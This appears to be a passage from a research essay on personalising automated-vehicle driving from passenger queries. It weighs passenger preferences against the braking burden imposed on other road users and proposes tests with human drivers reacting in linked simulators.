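Suppose we add a feature called burden to the lorry example, measuring how hard the approaching driver has to brake, from 0 to 1. Without this feature, overtaking scores 0.28 higher than following for a hurried passenger. If overtaking has a burden of 0.5 and following has none, the car will overtake unless the penalty on burden has a weight above 0.56. The passenger's answers to queries can show how much they mind making someone else brake, but not how much weight the other driver deserves.

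There are good reasons to let passengers choose how the car drives. People already choose how assertively to drive, within the law, and may not want to give up that choice when a computer drives. Passenger discomfort can also make the car less safe. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study of experts' views, one expert argued that anxious passengers may override the automation or switch it off. Another advised against needless yielding, which can confuse passengers, as long as the car still accounts for other road users. Passengers' preferences may also often be harmless, since the students in Basu and colleagues' 2017 study tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did.

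The case for counting other road users is that they bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. A passenger looking ahead may not notice that the driver behind had to brake. Wen and colleagues argue that automated cars should drive more selflessly than people because they can sense their surroundings better. An aggressive setting could also affect far more traffic than one aggressive driver does, because a manufacturer could install it in thousands of cars.

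Considering other drivers can sometimes mean driving less defensively. A cautious passenger's car that stays behind a lorry for ten minutes holds up everyone behind it, and a car that brakes sharply at every doubt is more likely to be hit from behind. If unexpected caution contributes to the rear-end collisions in California, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would allow, a somewhat more assertive car could be better for everyone.

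The passenger's claim seems strongest when the choice hardly affects anyone else, such as how gently to accelerate on an empty road. It is much weaker when the choice forces another driver to brake or swerve. One compromise would be to limit what the car may impose on others, similar to the traffic rules written as formulas, and let it use the passenger's preferences to choose among the remaining options. For example, the limit might be that a merge may not require another driver who reacts within one second to brake harder than 2 m/s². Pulling out 30 metres ahead of the faster car would break this limit because it requires 2.5 m/s². Pulling out 40 metres ahead would require only 1.7 m/s², so the car could use the passenger's weights to decide.

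Somebody would still have to choose the limit. Researchers could ask other drivers, showing them the same merge from the driver's seat of the approaching car. The answers may differ between places, and *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) calls for more work on cultural differences in driving norms. It also describes new research on driving models that include courtesy and social value orientation, a measure of how much someone values other people's outcomes relative to their own.

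### Tests with drivers who react

Scarì and colleagues explain why simulated traffic is weak evidence about real interactions. Replayed recordings don't react, and simple driver models such as the IDM are known to misrepresent human behaviour. Neither shows how safe a human driver would feel. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise popular simulators, including SUMO and CARLA. They say rule-based models capture important overall traffic patterns, but not the variety of individual drivers.

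More realistic simulated drivers would help. *ReactDrive* (November 2026) presents a learned simulator that generates video of other road users responding to a chosen manoeuvre. People compared its videos with those from five other systems and preferred its reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons. Adding its simulated drives to a planner's training data also gave the best overall score on the NAVSIM benchmark. But people judged whether the reactions looked plausible. Recordings can't confirm that the reactions are right, because they show only what drivers did, not what they would have done if, for example, the car had merged earlier. Even so, query clips with plausible reactions would be more informative than clips in which other drivers follow a fixed path.

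A more direct test is to put a person in the other car. Scarì and colleagues had people in a driving simulator merge onto a motorway alongside a car run by an interaction-aware controller, and used merges between two human drivers as a baseline. They measured perceived safety, workload and merging success, and asked how aggressive or predictable the other vehicle seemed. They report that combining these measures can reveal critical differences in drivers' experience. The same test would work for a controller that had learned from queries, though this one had not.

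Recent studies of personalised driving have mostly asked for the opinions of people inside the car or people watching a video:

- The people in Schwager and colleagues' simulator study rated a system that always obeyed the speed limit at first, but could exceed it once it had learned from their corrections. The study concerned the speeds people choose when traffic doesn't constrain them, so it did not measure how this affects others.
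- In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), 50 participants compared a personalised policy with a baseline on two routes, and 76% and 72% preferred the personalised one. The benchmark is closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affect what it encounters next, but participants were judging the driving style.
- For *Drive My Way*, people watched short clips and judged whether the driving matched a conservative, neutral or aggressive instruction. An aggressive manoeuvre can do well on this test whatever it does to the other drivers.

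None of these studies includes an experiment in which some people train a car with their answers and others drive around it. Passengers could train a conservative and an aggressive version of the car, and drivers in linked simulators could meet both without knowing which was which. Researchers would record how hard those drivers braked, how close they came to a collision and how safe they felt, along with the passengers' ratings. Wang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Schwager and colleagues all leave tests in real vehicles to future work. Such tests would need to last long enough for other drivers to adapt, because people who learn that a car always yields may start to cut in front of it.
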